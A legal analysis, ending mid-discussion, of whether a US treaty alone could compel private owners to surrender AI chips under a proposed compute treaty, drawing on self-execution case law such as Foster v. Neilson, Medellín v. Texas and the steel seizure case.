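# Whether the US treaty power alone can compel private parties to surrender AI hardware

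## What a compute treaty would require of chip owners

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits or monitors AI chips and their use. AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers who fear that developers will build AI beyond human control have drafted texts for one. They concentrate on chips because chips are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. Many of the chips belong to private American companies.

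A President can bind the United States to a treaty with the votes of two thirds of the senators present and no vote in the House of Representatives. Whether such a treaty could force companies to give up their hardware without a further act of Congress depends on what it requires of owners. Under American law, Congress would probably have to legislate for much of what a surrender would involve, especially money and criminal punishment.

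### The MIRI draft

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an early draft treaty in 2023. Its main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems using more computing power than an agreed threshold. A cap by itself would let companies keep their chips but restrict how they use them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft and goes further. It came in November 2025 from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, inspect mid-sized ones and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will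 for this does not yet exist. Article V, on "chip consolidation", contains the duties that matter most to chip owners.

Article V applies to "covered clusters", which are sets of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. The duty would therefore extend beyond the few companies that train the largest models to universities and firms with a rack or two of servers.

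The number 16 comes from a calculation about training time. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which training is monitored under the draft. They take about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which training is illegal. An owner below the 16-H100 threshold could do small training runs unobserved, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

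The threshold could also change. The coalition's technical body would review it, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible later figure. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of that body could change the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The United States would have a seat on the Council and a veto. Even so, the owner of ten H100s could become subject to the treaty without a vote by any American legislator on the change.

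Governments would have 120 days from entry into force to find all covered clusters on their territory, inventory them and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline, each government would file a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Splitting a cluster to get under the threshold would be a violation. Any planned transfer of AI chips, even inside one country, would need 14 days' notice and approval from the technical body, which would presumptively approve sales between member states and deny sales to outsiders.

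The 120-day timetable looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but accept that moving chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might first have to expand. Legislation could take even longer. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the statute that applied it to private companies in October 1998, about eighteen months later. A government that meant to meet the 120-day deadline would want its statute ready before the treaty took effect.

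### Monitoring, relocation and surrender

The draft would put three different burdens on owners, and they raise different legal problems.

Owners of large data centres would mostly face monitoring, and their chips would stay where they are and remain private property. Article VII would require the owners to accept continuous on-site verification, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared workloads to check the declarations. The technical body could also limit the speed of the chips, the bandwidth between them or the numerical precision of their calculations. Scher and colleagues cite a domestic precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear plant.

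The comparison fits the inspectors better than it fits another part of Article VII. If the technical body concluded that it could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the chips would have to be off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The owner would keep full title to the chips but earn nothing from them. Monitoring can therefore cost an owner nearly as much as losing the chips.

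Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored facility, keeping title and using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this overly onerous, since cloud customers already use machines in other people's buildings. But cloud customers can choose their provider and leave, while an owner under Article V could do neither freely and might have to move the chips again if the technical body asked for fewer sites. Article V also does not specify who pays for transport, floor space or electricity.

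The draft makes limited use of surrender, in which the owner loses title or the chips are destroyed. Article V does not order anyone to hand over working chips. Its destruction rules cover broken, surplus or decommissioned chips, which would count as functional until the technical body certified their destruction. Owners would need express permission to salvage or resell parts, so they would lose most of the second-hand value of old hardware.

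Owners could lose working chips against their will under the enforcement articles. If the Executive Council found that a country had broken the agreement, it could require "relinquishment of AI hardware" under Article XI. Article XII would permit other countries, as a last resort, to seize or destroy covered clusters. Article XI applies only to violations by member states, while Article XII covers both states and other actors. A company that had obeyed every rule could therefore lose its chips because its government had run a secret project.

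A different treaty might make surrender the general rule. Scher and colleagues considered having existing chips destroyed, which would force anyone who wanted to cheat to first rebuild the means of making chips, a slow process that is hard to hide. They decided this advantage was not clearly worth losing all the permitted uses of AI. Negotiators who trusted inspections less could reach the opposite conclusion, so the law on compelled surrender matters even though the leading draft mostly avoids requiring surrender.

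MIRI's draft says little about how the United States would impose these requirements at home. It suggests that consolidation "might run through" the Takings Clause, under which the government may take private property for public use if it pays. The clause fits surrender better than a scheme that leaves title with the owner, because inspection and limits on use look more like regulation than acquisition. The draft's other precedents for controlling private industry are the 1998 chemical weapons statute and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. In both cases Congress legislated rather than relying on the treaty alone. Article IX of the draft, on research bans, likewise has each government enact or amend statutes as necessary to punish violators.

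### The constitutional rules

The Treaty Clause, in Article II of the US Constitution, gives the President the power to make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, which state judges must follow even when it conflicts with their own state's law. The Necessary and Proper Clause, in Article I, lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry out its own powers and those of the rest of the federal government, including the power to make treaties.

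The other two passages limit federal power. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and litigants have invoked it against treaties on matters that states usually regulate. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation, normally the property's fair market value at the time of the taking, when the government takes private property for public use.

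Not every international agreement goes through the Treaty Clause. American practice knows three kinds:

- An Article II treaty has the consent of two thirds of the senators present.
- A congressional-executive agreement has the approval of both houses by ordinary statute, which takes a simple majority in each. The North American Free Trade Agreement is an example.
- A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional powers. Presidents have used such agreements to settle financial claims between countries, among other things.

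Lawyers often call the last two executive agreements, since the President makes both without the Senate's treaty vote. All three kinds can bind the United States equally under international law. Of the nearly 16,000 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1946 and 1999, only 912 went to the Senate as Article II treaties. However, arms control agreements have usually been Article II treaties, and a compute treaty resembles an arms control agreement more than a trade agreement. MIRI's team calls its text an agreement, a word that covers all three kinds.

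Compelling owners by treaty alone means compelling them without an act of Congress. The Senate's consent to a treaty is not such an act, because a statute must pass both houses and then be signed by the President or passed over his veto. A President who used powers from an older statute to enforce a treaty would not be relying on the treaty alone, and a congressional-executive agreement also rests on a statute. The hard cases are the Article II treaty and the sole executive agreement, which has a weaker claim to bind anyone within the United States.

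Treaties and federal statutes rank equally, below the Constitution. When a treaty and a statute conflict, courts apply the later one, provided the treaty provision is self-executing, meaning courts apply it as domestic law without a further act of Congress. In the Head Money Cases (1884), shipping companies objected that a federal charge on arriving immigrants violated earlier treaties. The Supreme Court upheld the charge because Congress may override a treaty with a later statute. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Court gave effect to the later treaty, holding that a 1924 treaty with Britain had narrowed the power to seize British ships that Congress had granted in a 1922 tariff law.

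Even if a compute treaty bound chip owners directly, they could ask Congress for a statute releasing them. Under the later-in-time rule, American courts would follow that statute, although the United States would then be breaking its promise to the other countries. A treaty that Congress opposed would therefore give foreign partners little security, even if it could take effect without help from Congress.

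### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Governments are far from agreeing to any of these terms. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents. The American side named the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for reporting incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

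Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Another meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. The chip restrictions in the news that month were American export controls, which the Commerce Department had tightened days before the summit. These limit what Chinese buyers can obtain and do not require American owners to give up anything.

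Domestically, the administration has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Officials met the signatories, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, on 3 December. The dates they set, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), include the end of December for hiring an external auditor and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal standards. These commitments concern how AI models behave and how the companies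 supervise them, and do not affect chip ownership.

The strictest American proposal of the autumn would go through Congress and needs no treaty. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January. Companies that violated the ban could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison.

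## When treaty text binds private owners without an act of Congress

A treaty that the President ratifies with the Senate's consent binds the United States towards the other countries that join it, but a company that owns chips in the United States has a duty under American law only if the provision is self-executing. Otherwise the company can lawfully keep the chips, and other governments can complain only to the US government.

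Courts decide provision by provision, mainly from the wording, whether a treaty binds private owners without an act of Congress. They developed this test in disputes over land, debts and captured ships, and in some of these a private person lost property because of a treaty.

### Two readings of one article

Spain ceded Florida to the United States in a treaty of February 1819. Private owners probably held about three million of the territory's nearly thirty million acres under Spanish grants, and Article 8 dealt with their titles. In the English text, grants made before 24 January 1818 "shall be ratified and confirmed to the persons in possession". Chief Justice John Marshall interpreted that provision for the Supreme Court in 1829 and 1833 and reached opposite results.

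The U.S. Supreme Court case *Foster & Elam v. Neilson* (1829), usually called *Foster v. Neilson*, concerned a tract about thirty miles east of the Mississippi. James Foster and Pleasants Elam claimed it under a Spanish governor's 1804 grant of 40,000 arpents, or about 34,000 acres. The land lay in a strip that the United States and Spain had both claimed. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Foster v. Neilson*, call the border dispute particularly heated. The American government argued that it had bought the strip from France in 1803 as part of Louisiana, so a Spanish governor had no power to grant land there a year later. The Court accepted the government's position on the boundary, which was enough to defeat the claim, but Marshall gave Article 8 as a further reason.

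Marshall wrote that a treaty is a contract between nations, which each nation normally carries out by its own methods. The American Constitution changes this by making treaties the law of the land. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that courts must treat a treaty like a statute "whenever it operates of itself, without the aid of any legislative provision". But if a country instead promises to do something later, the legislature has to act before a court has any rule to apply. The phrase "shall be ratified and confirmed" seemed to Marshall to be "the language of contract". The United States had promised that Congress would confirm the grants, but Congress had not confirmed this one, so Foster and Elam had no title that a court could enforce.

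Juan Percheman's claim was smaller, and it succeeded. He was a Spanish officer, and in 1815 the governor of East Florida gave him 2,000 acres for helping to defend the province in 1812 and 1813. American commissioners rejected his claim after the cession, but a territorial court upheld it and the government appealed. In *United States v. Percheman* (1833), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Spanish text of Article 8, which it had not seen in 1829. The Spanish and English texts were both originals. The Spanish one, in translation, provided that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", so they needed no act of Congress to confirm them.

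Marshall still thought the English words were properly words of contract that provided for a later statute. But they could also mean that the treaty confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", and he chose that meaning, which made the English and Spanish texts agree. He added that the Court would probably have read the article this way in 1829 if it had known of the Spanish wording.

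Besides the new translation, Marshall now relied on the custom that a new sovereign leaves private property alone, even after a conquest. The grantees would have kept their land even without Article 8, so the United States had no reason to insist that Congress first confirm titles that were already good. He concluded that no reading of the article should make private property less secure than its "positive words require".

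This reasoning would be awkward for a government trying to use a treaty against chip owners. In *Percheman*, direct effect protected an owner from the government. A government that claimed chips under a vague treaty provision would be relying on direct effect to take property from its owners, who could cite Marshall's preference for secure property in their defense.

In *Garcia v. Lee* (1838), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the new reading to land that belonged to Spain when Spanish authorities granted it. Claims in the disputed strip, such as Foster and Elam's, therefore still failed.

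### Treaties that cost Americans property

*Ware v. Hylton* (1796) is the strongest early precedent for a treaty that takes something from a private American. Under a Virginia statute passed during the Revolutionary War, debtors paid money they owed British creditors into a state fund. The peace treaty of 1783 then promised that creditors on either side would "meet with no lawful impediment" to recovering their debts in full. A British creditor sued a Virginian who had paid the state. Congress had passed no statute to carry out the treaty, but the U.S. Supreme Court applied it, struck down the Virginia law and held the debtor liable. Justice Stephen Breyer recounted the case in his dissent in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the leading modern decision on self-execution.

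The debtor therefore had to pay a debt that his own state had treated as discharged. Marshall, then a lawyer in private practice, had argued the debtors' side. Justice Samuel Chase had no doubt that the government could sacrifice private interests to secure peace, but he wrote that "ample compensation ought to be made to all the debtors" whom the treaty had injured, and he cited the Takings Clause. He could not order the payment because the case was between a creditor and a debtor, and the government was not a party.

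*United States v. Schooner Peggy* (1801) arose from an American armed vessel's capture of the French schooner *Peggy* in April 1800, during an undeclared naval war with France. That September, a federal court condemned her as a lawful prize, which entitled the captors to a share of her value. At the end of the month, American and French negotiators signed a convention under which each side would return captured property "not yet definitively condemned". Chief Justice Marshall held that the condemnation was not definitive because an appeal was pending. The treaty had become law by the time the Court decided the case, so the Court applied it and the captors lost their prize.

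Chase treated compensation as a matter of constitutional principle, but Marshall left it to the political branches. If the nation had given up its citizens' vested rights, Marshall wrote, it was "not for the court, but for the government" to consider whether to compensate them. Neither justice could direct people who lost their rights to a court that would hear a general claim for compensation, because it was not until 1887 that Congress passed the Tucker Act, under which owners now bring such claims against the United States.

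Both cases support the view that a treaty can defeat a private property interest without a statute, but neither closely resembles an order that a domestic industry hand over its equipment.

The British creditor in *Ware* already had an ordinary claim for debt. The treaty removed a state law that blocked the claim, leaving the debtor owing money he had agreed to pay. The owner of a covered cluster under the MIRI draft has no existing duty to deliver the chips to anyone, so a treaty would have to create that duty as well as remove any obstacle to it.

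The captors of the *Peggy* had a recent wartime claim that was still in litigation, and the Court only had to refuse to condemn a ship that a treaty required the United States to return. Marshall conceded that restoring property, taken by itself, might be a job for the executive. Most chips would not be in litigation, so a court would have to begin by ordering a company to give up machines it had lawfully bought and was using.

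Aviation is a closer parallel, at least for duties on an industry. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for certain losses on international flights, and the Supreme Court has applied it without an implementing statute. Breyer's dissent cites three such cases, from 1984, 1999 and 2004. Trans World Airlines, an American company, was a party to the first. The convention names the carrier as the one who must pay and sets conditions that a judge can check. A drafter trying to bind chip owners directly could learn from that wording. But the airline's duty is to compensate someone after an accident, through a private lawsuit, and it does not have to surrender its aircraft.

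Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing. In 12 of them, the provision displaced state or territorial law or policy. The subjects he mentioned include inheritance, land ownership, trademarks, extradition and immunity from state taxes. *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley 2009) reports Tim Wu's finding that, throughout the country's history, American courts consistently enforced treaties when a state had broken them, but often held back when they thought enforcement would conflict with the wishes of Congress or sometimes the executive. Breyer's list is therefore weaker support for compelling chip surrender than its length suggests. A company that kept its chips would be relying on its property rights and the absence of a federal statute requiring surrender, and there might be no conflicting state law for the treaty to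 displace.

### Medellín v. Texas

*Medellín* arose from the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national who had lived in the United States since before he started school, confessed to taking part, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The police had not told him that he could ask them to notify the Mexican consulate, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. He first raised this after his conviction, and the Texas courts held that he was too late.

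Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between countries. In *Avena* (2004), the court found that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and required it to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, even if state rules barred their claims as late. Medellín returned to the Texas courts, arguing that the Supremacy Clause already made the *Avena* judgment binding on them. He also relied on a memorandum from President George W. Bush, which the Supreme Court separately rejected as a source of domestic law.

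Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the judgment, but held that the obligation was not domestic law that a Texas court had to apply. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result, and three justices dissented.

The majority found no provision that gave the judgment domestic force. The United States had joined an Optional Protocol that let the International Court hear disputes under the convention, but Roberts read it as granting only jurisdiction, since a country can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to be bound by the result. The duty to obey came from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The majority read these words as a commitment to take future action through the political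 branches. Roberts noted that the article did not provide that the United States "shall" or "must" comply, and that it was not a directive to domestic courts.

The Charter's remedy also supported this conclusion. When a country ignores a judgment, the other country can go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts inferred that the President and the Senate had kept the option of not complying. If judgments took effect automatically in American courts, "[t]here would be nothing to veto". He also gave weight to the executive branch's consistent view that the treaties did not create domestically enforceable law. Although 47 countries had joined the protocol, Medellín could not name one that treated the International Court's judgments as binding in its own courts.

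Breyer disagreed with the majority's reading of the Charter. A 1939 dictionary defined "undertake" as putting oneself under an obligation to perform, and the equally authoritative Spanish text expressed that obligation more firmly. His larger objection was that the majority looked for a sentence about direct effect in American courts. In Britain, treaties almost always need an act of Parliament before they change domestic law, while the Netherlands can apply many of them directly. Negotiators from such different systems have little reason to agree on such a sentence, so its absence, Breyer wrote, "proves nothing at all".

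Breyer's more practical test would instead have made a provision more likely to be self-executing if it concerned private legal rights, such as property, and set definite standards that judges could apply. A provision would have been less likely to qualify if enforcing it would cause constitutional controversy, bring courts into conflict with the other branches or require judges to create a new kind of lawsuit. Roberts replied that under this method senators would not be sure what they were voting for until a judge told them.

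*Medellín* does not settle how explicit a treaty must be to take effect without legislation. Roberts called it a caricature of his opinion to say that a treaty must provide for self-execution in "talismanic words". But a few pages later he wrote that a President who wants a treaty to have domestic effect can ensure that it contains "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability". Older cases gave treaties direct effect on the basis of much less explicit language. Still, a government that needed thousands of chips within 120 days would be unwise to rely on a generous reading, and plain wording would have little downside in court.

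### What it means for a treaty not to be self-executing

Roberts defined a non-self-executing treaty as one that "does not by itself give rise to domestically enforceable federal law". This definition is hard to reconcile with the Supremacy Clause, which covers "all Treaties" made under the authority of the United States. Legal scholars disagree about how to do so, and the answer a court accepts would affect how it reads an unclear clause in a compute treaty.

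Vázquez (2008), in *Treaties as Law of the Land*, argues from the constitutional text that treaties are law in the same sense as statutes, so courts should presume that treaties are enforceable in the same circumstances as statutes. Only a clear statement that a treaty obligation needs legislation should overcome this presumption. He considers it untenable to say that a non-self-executing treaty lacks the force of domestic law, because such a treaty is law addressed to the legislature. He recognises that *Medellín* seems unfavourable to his argument, but reads it narrowly, as a case about an obligation that required a kind of discretion judges do not have.

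Vázquez also criticises lower courts for putting obstacles in the way of treaty claims that they would never apply to claims under statutes. His example is *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, in which a prisoner argued that his military trial would violate the Geneva Conventions. The federal appeals court in Washington answered that the enforcement of treaties depends on the interest and honour of governments. Vázquez thinks no court would have hesitated to enforce the same protection if it had been in a statute. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision.

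Bradley does not think that the Supremacy Clause settles how far courts should enforce treaties. He thinks this depends mainly on what the President and the Senate intended, rather than on what all the countries in the treaty intended together. He also doubts that courts must treat treaties and statutes alike because the two have equal legal status. Every treaty, in his view, is part of a political relationship with another country, and concerns about reciprocity, reputation and national interest can be a reason to leave enforcement to the political branches. He considers *Medellín* broadly right, although ambiguous.

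Ramsey (2015), in *A Textual Approach to Treaty Non-Self-Execution*, accepts part of each position. He agrees with Vázquez that all valid treaties are supreme law and bind judges. But a treaty provision may call for an action that courts cannot appropriately take, and then judges follow the treaty by waiting for another branch to act. Whether judges must wait therefore depends on the treaty's wording, regardless of any unstated wishes of the President and the Senate. Ramsey thinks this explains *Medellín* without implying that some treaties are not law.

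John Yoo, whose work Bradley summarises, takes the position least favourable to direct effect, arguing that the Constitution's framers did not expect treaties to operate as domestic law on matters within Congress's legislative power. Those matters would include most rules about chips, because companies buy and sell chips across state and national borders. As a fallback, Yoo proposed that courts require a clear statement before treating a treaty as self-executing. Bradley notes that courts have often enforced treaties without asking whether Congress could have legislated on the subject, so Yoo's stronger argument does not describe what courts do.

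An unclear clause would bind owners under Vázquez's presumption but not under the fallback version of Yoo's argument. The American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of foreign relations law, a summary that judges often consult, found no general presumption in either direction. But Bradley observes that lower courts in recent decades have been reluctant to let private parties enforce treaties, especially treaties among many countries, which a compute treaty would probably be.

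### Senate declarations

The Senate can try to remove the doubt when it votes on a treaty. It has attached conditions to its consent since early in the country's history, and in the early 1990s it began declaring certain human rights treaties not self-executing. In 1992 it did so for Articles 1 to 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to Bradley, courts have consistently treated these declarations as settling whether the treaty is self-executing.

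The Senate and the executive gave several reasons for declaring these treaties non-self-executing. They thought American law already met the treaties' requirements, feared that slightly different wording would unsettle existing rights, and wanted certainty before anyone sued. They also wanted the House of Representatives to take part in any change to domestic rights, which is the reason most relevant to chips. Senators who insisted on a House vote over civil rights could easily insist on one before the government took billions of dollars' worth of private hardware.

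Some scholars consider the declarations invalid because the Supremacy Clause makes treaties law without letting the Senate suspend that effect. But Vázquez thinks the President and the Senate may limit a treaty's domestic effect in this way. Ramsey's argument is less favorable to the declarations, since he denies that American intentions alone can release judges from a treaty that binds them.

After *Medellín* the Senate began to state its view on self-execution more often in its formal resolutions of consent, and for the first time it declared some treaties to be self-executing. Such a declaration would be an obvious tool for a President who wanted a compute treaty to bind owners at once. The countries could agree on general language while the Senate addressed the treaty's effect in American courts.

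A declaration of self-execution is also less secure than one of non-self-execution, because it is supposed to turn an agreement into law that binds private people, while the other leaves domestic law as it was. Vázquez argues that declarations of self-execution would have a weaker legal basis if the Constitution's default rule were against self-execution. Bradley adds that the Senate had not been recommending that the new declarations be included in the ratification document sent to the other countries. An owner could then argue that the words creating the duty were never part of the treaty the President made. A self-execution provision in the treaty itself would avoid this argument.

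### Rewriting the duty for owners

The MIRI draft puts its duties on the countries that join it, in the form "Each Party ensures". Under Article V, the United States would have to ensure that covered clusters were in declared facilities. A US company would not be a party, so no sentence in that form would order it to do anything.

"Ensures" is arguably firmer than "undertakes to comply", because it describes a result that the country must achieve. But the government can still choose how to achieve it. Officials could buy the chips, negotiate with the owners, use an existing statute or ask Congress for a new one. A judge who enforced Article V directly would have to choose among these methods, then decide which facility took which cluster and who paid for transport. The need to make those choices is a strong reason for a court to wait for another branch to act, under both Vázquez's narrow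 reading of *Medellín* and Ramsey's approach.

The draft's enforcement system further weakens the case for direct effect. If a country failed to consolidate its chips, the Executive Council would deal with the violation, and the United States would have a veto there. Roberts drew his inference about the Charter from a very similar arrangement. Owners could argue that the Senate had accepted a diplomatic remedy that the United States could block.

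A court would probably read Article V as calling for further action, even though it does not tell governments to enact or amend statutes as necessary, as Article IX does for research bans. A supporter of direct effect could argue from this difference that the drafters of Article V may have thought no legislation was necessary. But in his *Medellín* opinion, Stevens found that the Charter called for further action even though it lacked the kind of unambiguous language that rules out self-execution. His example of such language came from a plant protection treaty in which governments undertook to adopt "legislative, technical and administrative measures".

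Changing the phrase to "Each Party shall ensure" would not help much. The English text in *Foster* contained the word "shall", and Marshall still read it as a promise that Congress would act. The important change is to name the owner as the person with the duty and to state what a court must do. For a treaty that required surrender, a clause might read:

> Any person who owns a covered cluster in the United States shall deliver it to the nearest facility listed in Annex A within 120 days after this Agreement enters into force. Title passes to the United States on delivery. This article has effect as United States federal law upon ratification, without further legislation. United States district courts shall enforce it by injunction at the Attorney General's request.

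This clause would probably pass the *Medellín* test because it imposes the duty on a person rather than a government, fixes the date and place, and expressly provides for domestic enforcement. Stevens cited comparable wording in the Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States has not ratified, as an example of text that does incorporate international decisions into domestic law. Under that convention, decisions of a seabed disputes chamber are enforceable in member countries like orders of their highest courts.

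The clause would also do reasonably well under the scholars' tests. It easily satisfies Vázquez's presumption. Bradley's approach depends on what the President and the Senate intended, and a two-thirds vote for such explicit words would be good evidence of that. Ramsey's objection to giving judges tasks unsuited to them would mostly not apply, because courts can issue injunctions. The clause would satisfy Yoo's fallback rule but not his constitutional objection, because it regulates commerce without the House's approval.

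The clause might, surprisingly, be harder to enforce under Breyer's questions than under the majority's. Its subject is private property and its standards are definite, which favours enforcement. But it creates a new kind of lawsuit and would certainly start a constitutional controversy, which weighs against enforcement. Breyer might answer that the wording leaves no doubt about who is to act, but his dissent gives the factors no fixed weights.

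Negotiators might resist a paragraph about American district courts in an agreement with China and other countries, but they could put it in an annex that applied only to the United States. Other governments might even welcome it, since it would bind American companies without waiting for Congress.

Even explicit wording may not be enough. The 1965 convention on investment disputes requires each member to enforce money awards from the convention's tribunals as if they were final judgments of the member's own courts. This wording is far more mandatory than "undertakes to comply", but Congress still passed a statute to give the awards effect. Neither *Ware* nor *Schooner Peggy* dealt with a clause that required a whole class of owners to hand over property in everyday use, and judges might look hard for a reason not to be the first to enforce one.

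A clause that passes the test would count as federal law, but Congress would still have to provide any money and criminal penalties, and owners would keep their constitutional rights. According to Ramsey, a treaty that tried to exercise a power belonging only to Congress, such as appropriating money, would be unconstitutional in that respect, not merely non-self-executing. He thinks few such powers exist and that regulating commerce is not one of them. On that view, the delivery duty could stand even if a sentence appropriating money to pay the owners could not.

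### Changes that treaty bodies make later

The clause depends on the meaning of "covered cluster", which the draft lets its technical body change. If the threshold fell to eight H100s, someone who owned ten would have to surrender chips that were exempt when the Senate voted. The closest precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a 2006 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington.

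The case arose under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Developed countries had agreed to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses that the treaty's members approved. At later meetings, the members adopted decisions on the amounts for those uses and on conditions for using existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that allowed new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had not followed the conditions about stocks. In the Clean Air Act, Congress had allowed exemptions only to the extent consistent with the protocol, so the group argued that the members' decisions bound the agency.

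The court disagreed. It reasoned that if the later decisions were law, either Congress would have delegated lawmaking to an international body, or the countries would have amended a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. It avoided these constitutional problems by treating the decisions as political commitments that the countries could enforce through negotiation. The group lost even though it had a statute on its side, and someone who tried to enforce a new chip threshold under a treaty alone would have less to rely on.

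The precedent is an imperfect match because the MIRI draft expressly lets its technical body change the threshold, while the appeals court found no clear sign that the decisions on methyl bromide were meant to be binding in domestic courts. Two years later, in *Medellín*, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for treaties that give international rulings domestic effect. Roberts accepted that an agreement to do so "can be a treaty obligation like any other", if it is consistent with the Constitution. However, he was writing about judgments in particular disputes, and a new threshold looks more like legislation because it is a general rule for everyone with a similar number of chips.

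The draft's emergency procedure, which lets the head of the technical body alone change the threshold for thirty days, would be especially hard to defend. Under the rewritten clause, one international official could place a company under a federal duty to give up its property. The government might already own the company's chips by the time the change lapsed.

Drafters could reduce the problem by putting the lowest threshold into the treaty from the start. If the text covered every cluster above 8 H100s and allowed the technical body to exempt those between 8 and 16, the Senate would have voted on the full extent of the duty. Ending an exemption would then return owners to a rule the Senate had already approved. The body could still change owners' obligations, but only within that limit.

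A statute would offer more flexibility. Congress could direct an American agency to consider each new threshold and adopt it by regulation, or let each one take effect after a delay. In *Medellín*, Stevens suggested something similar for the International Court's judgments, citing a law that made international fishery agreements wait 120 days before taking effect. The same delay here would give Congress time to block a new threshold, but it would also give the owner of ten H100s time to sell them or move them abroad, unless the law froze transfers in the meantime.

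## Whether the President can order surrender on a treaty's authority

If Congress passed no statute to carry out a compute treaty, the President might try to order the surrender himself, for example by directing an agency to collect the chips. The Supreme Court's decisions almost certainly rule this out if the treaty is not self-executing. A self-executing treaty would give him a law to enforce, and the dispute would be about how he could enforce it.

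### The steel seizure

The closest precedent for a presidential order to take industrial property is the seizure of the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. The steel companies and their workers' union had failed to agree on new contracts in late 1951, and the union later called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defence, because nearly all weapons needed steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents were to continue managing the mills for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action.

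The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but the administration admitted it had not met them. It called one statute's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labour emergencies.

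Black found no authority in the Constitution either. Neither Truman's command of the armed forces nor his duty to execute the laws allowed him to seize domestic mills to prevent a strike, because the first did not extend that far and the second did not include making law. Black thought Congress could certainly have authorised the seizure, but Truman was carrying out his own policy.

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion and added a concurrence that courts now use as the standard framework. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

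- When Congress has expressly or impliedly authorised the action, the President's power is at its maximum, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the President has only his own powers, but in a "zone of twilight" he and Congress may share authority. Congress's failure to object can then help him.
- When the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only if the subject is his alone and Congress has no power over it.

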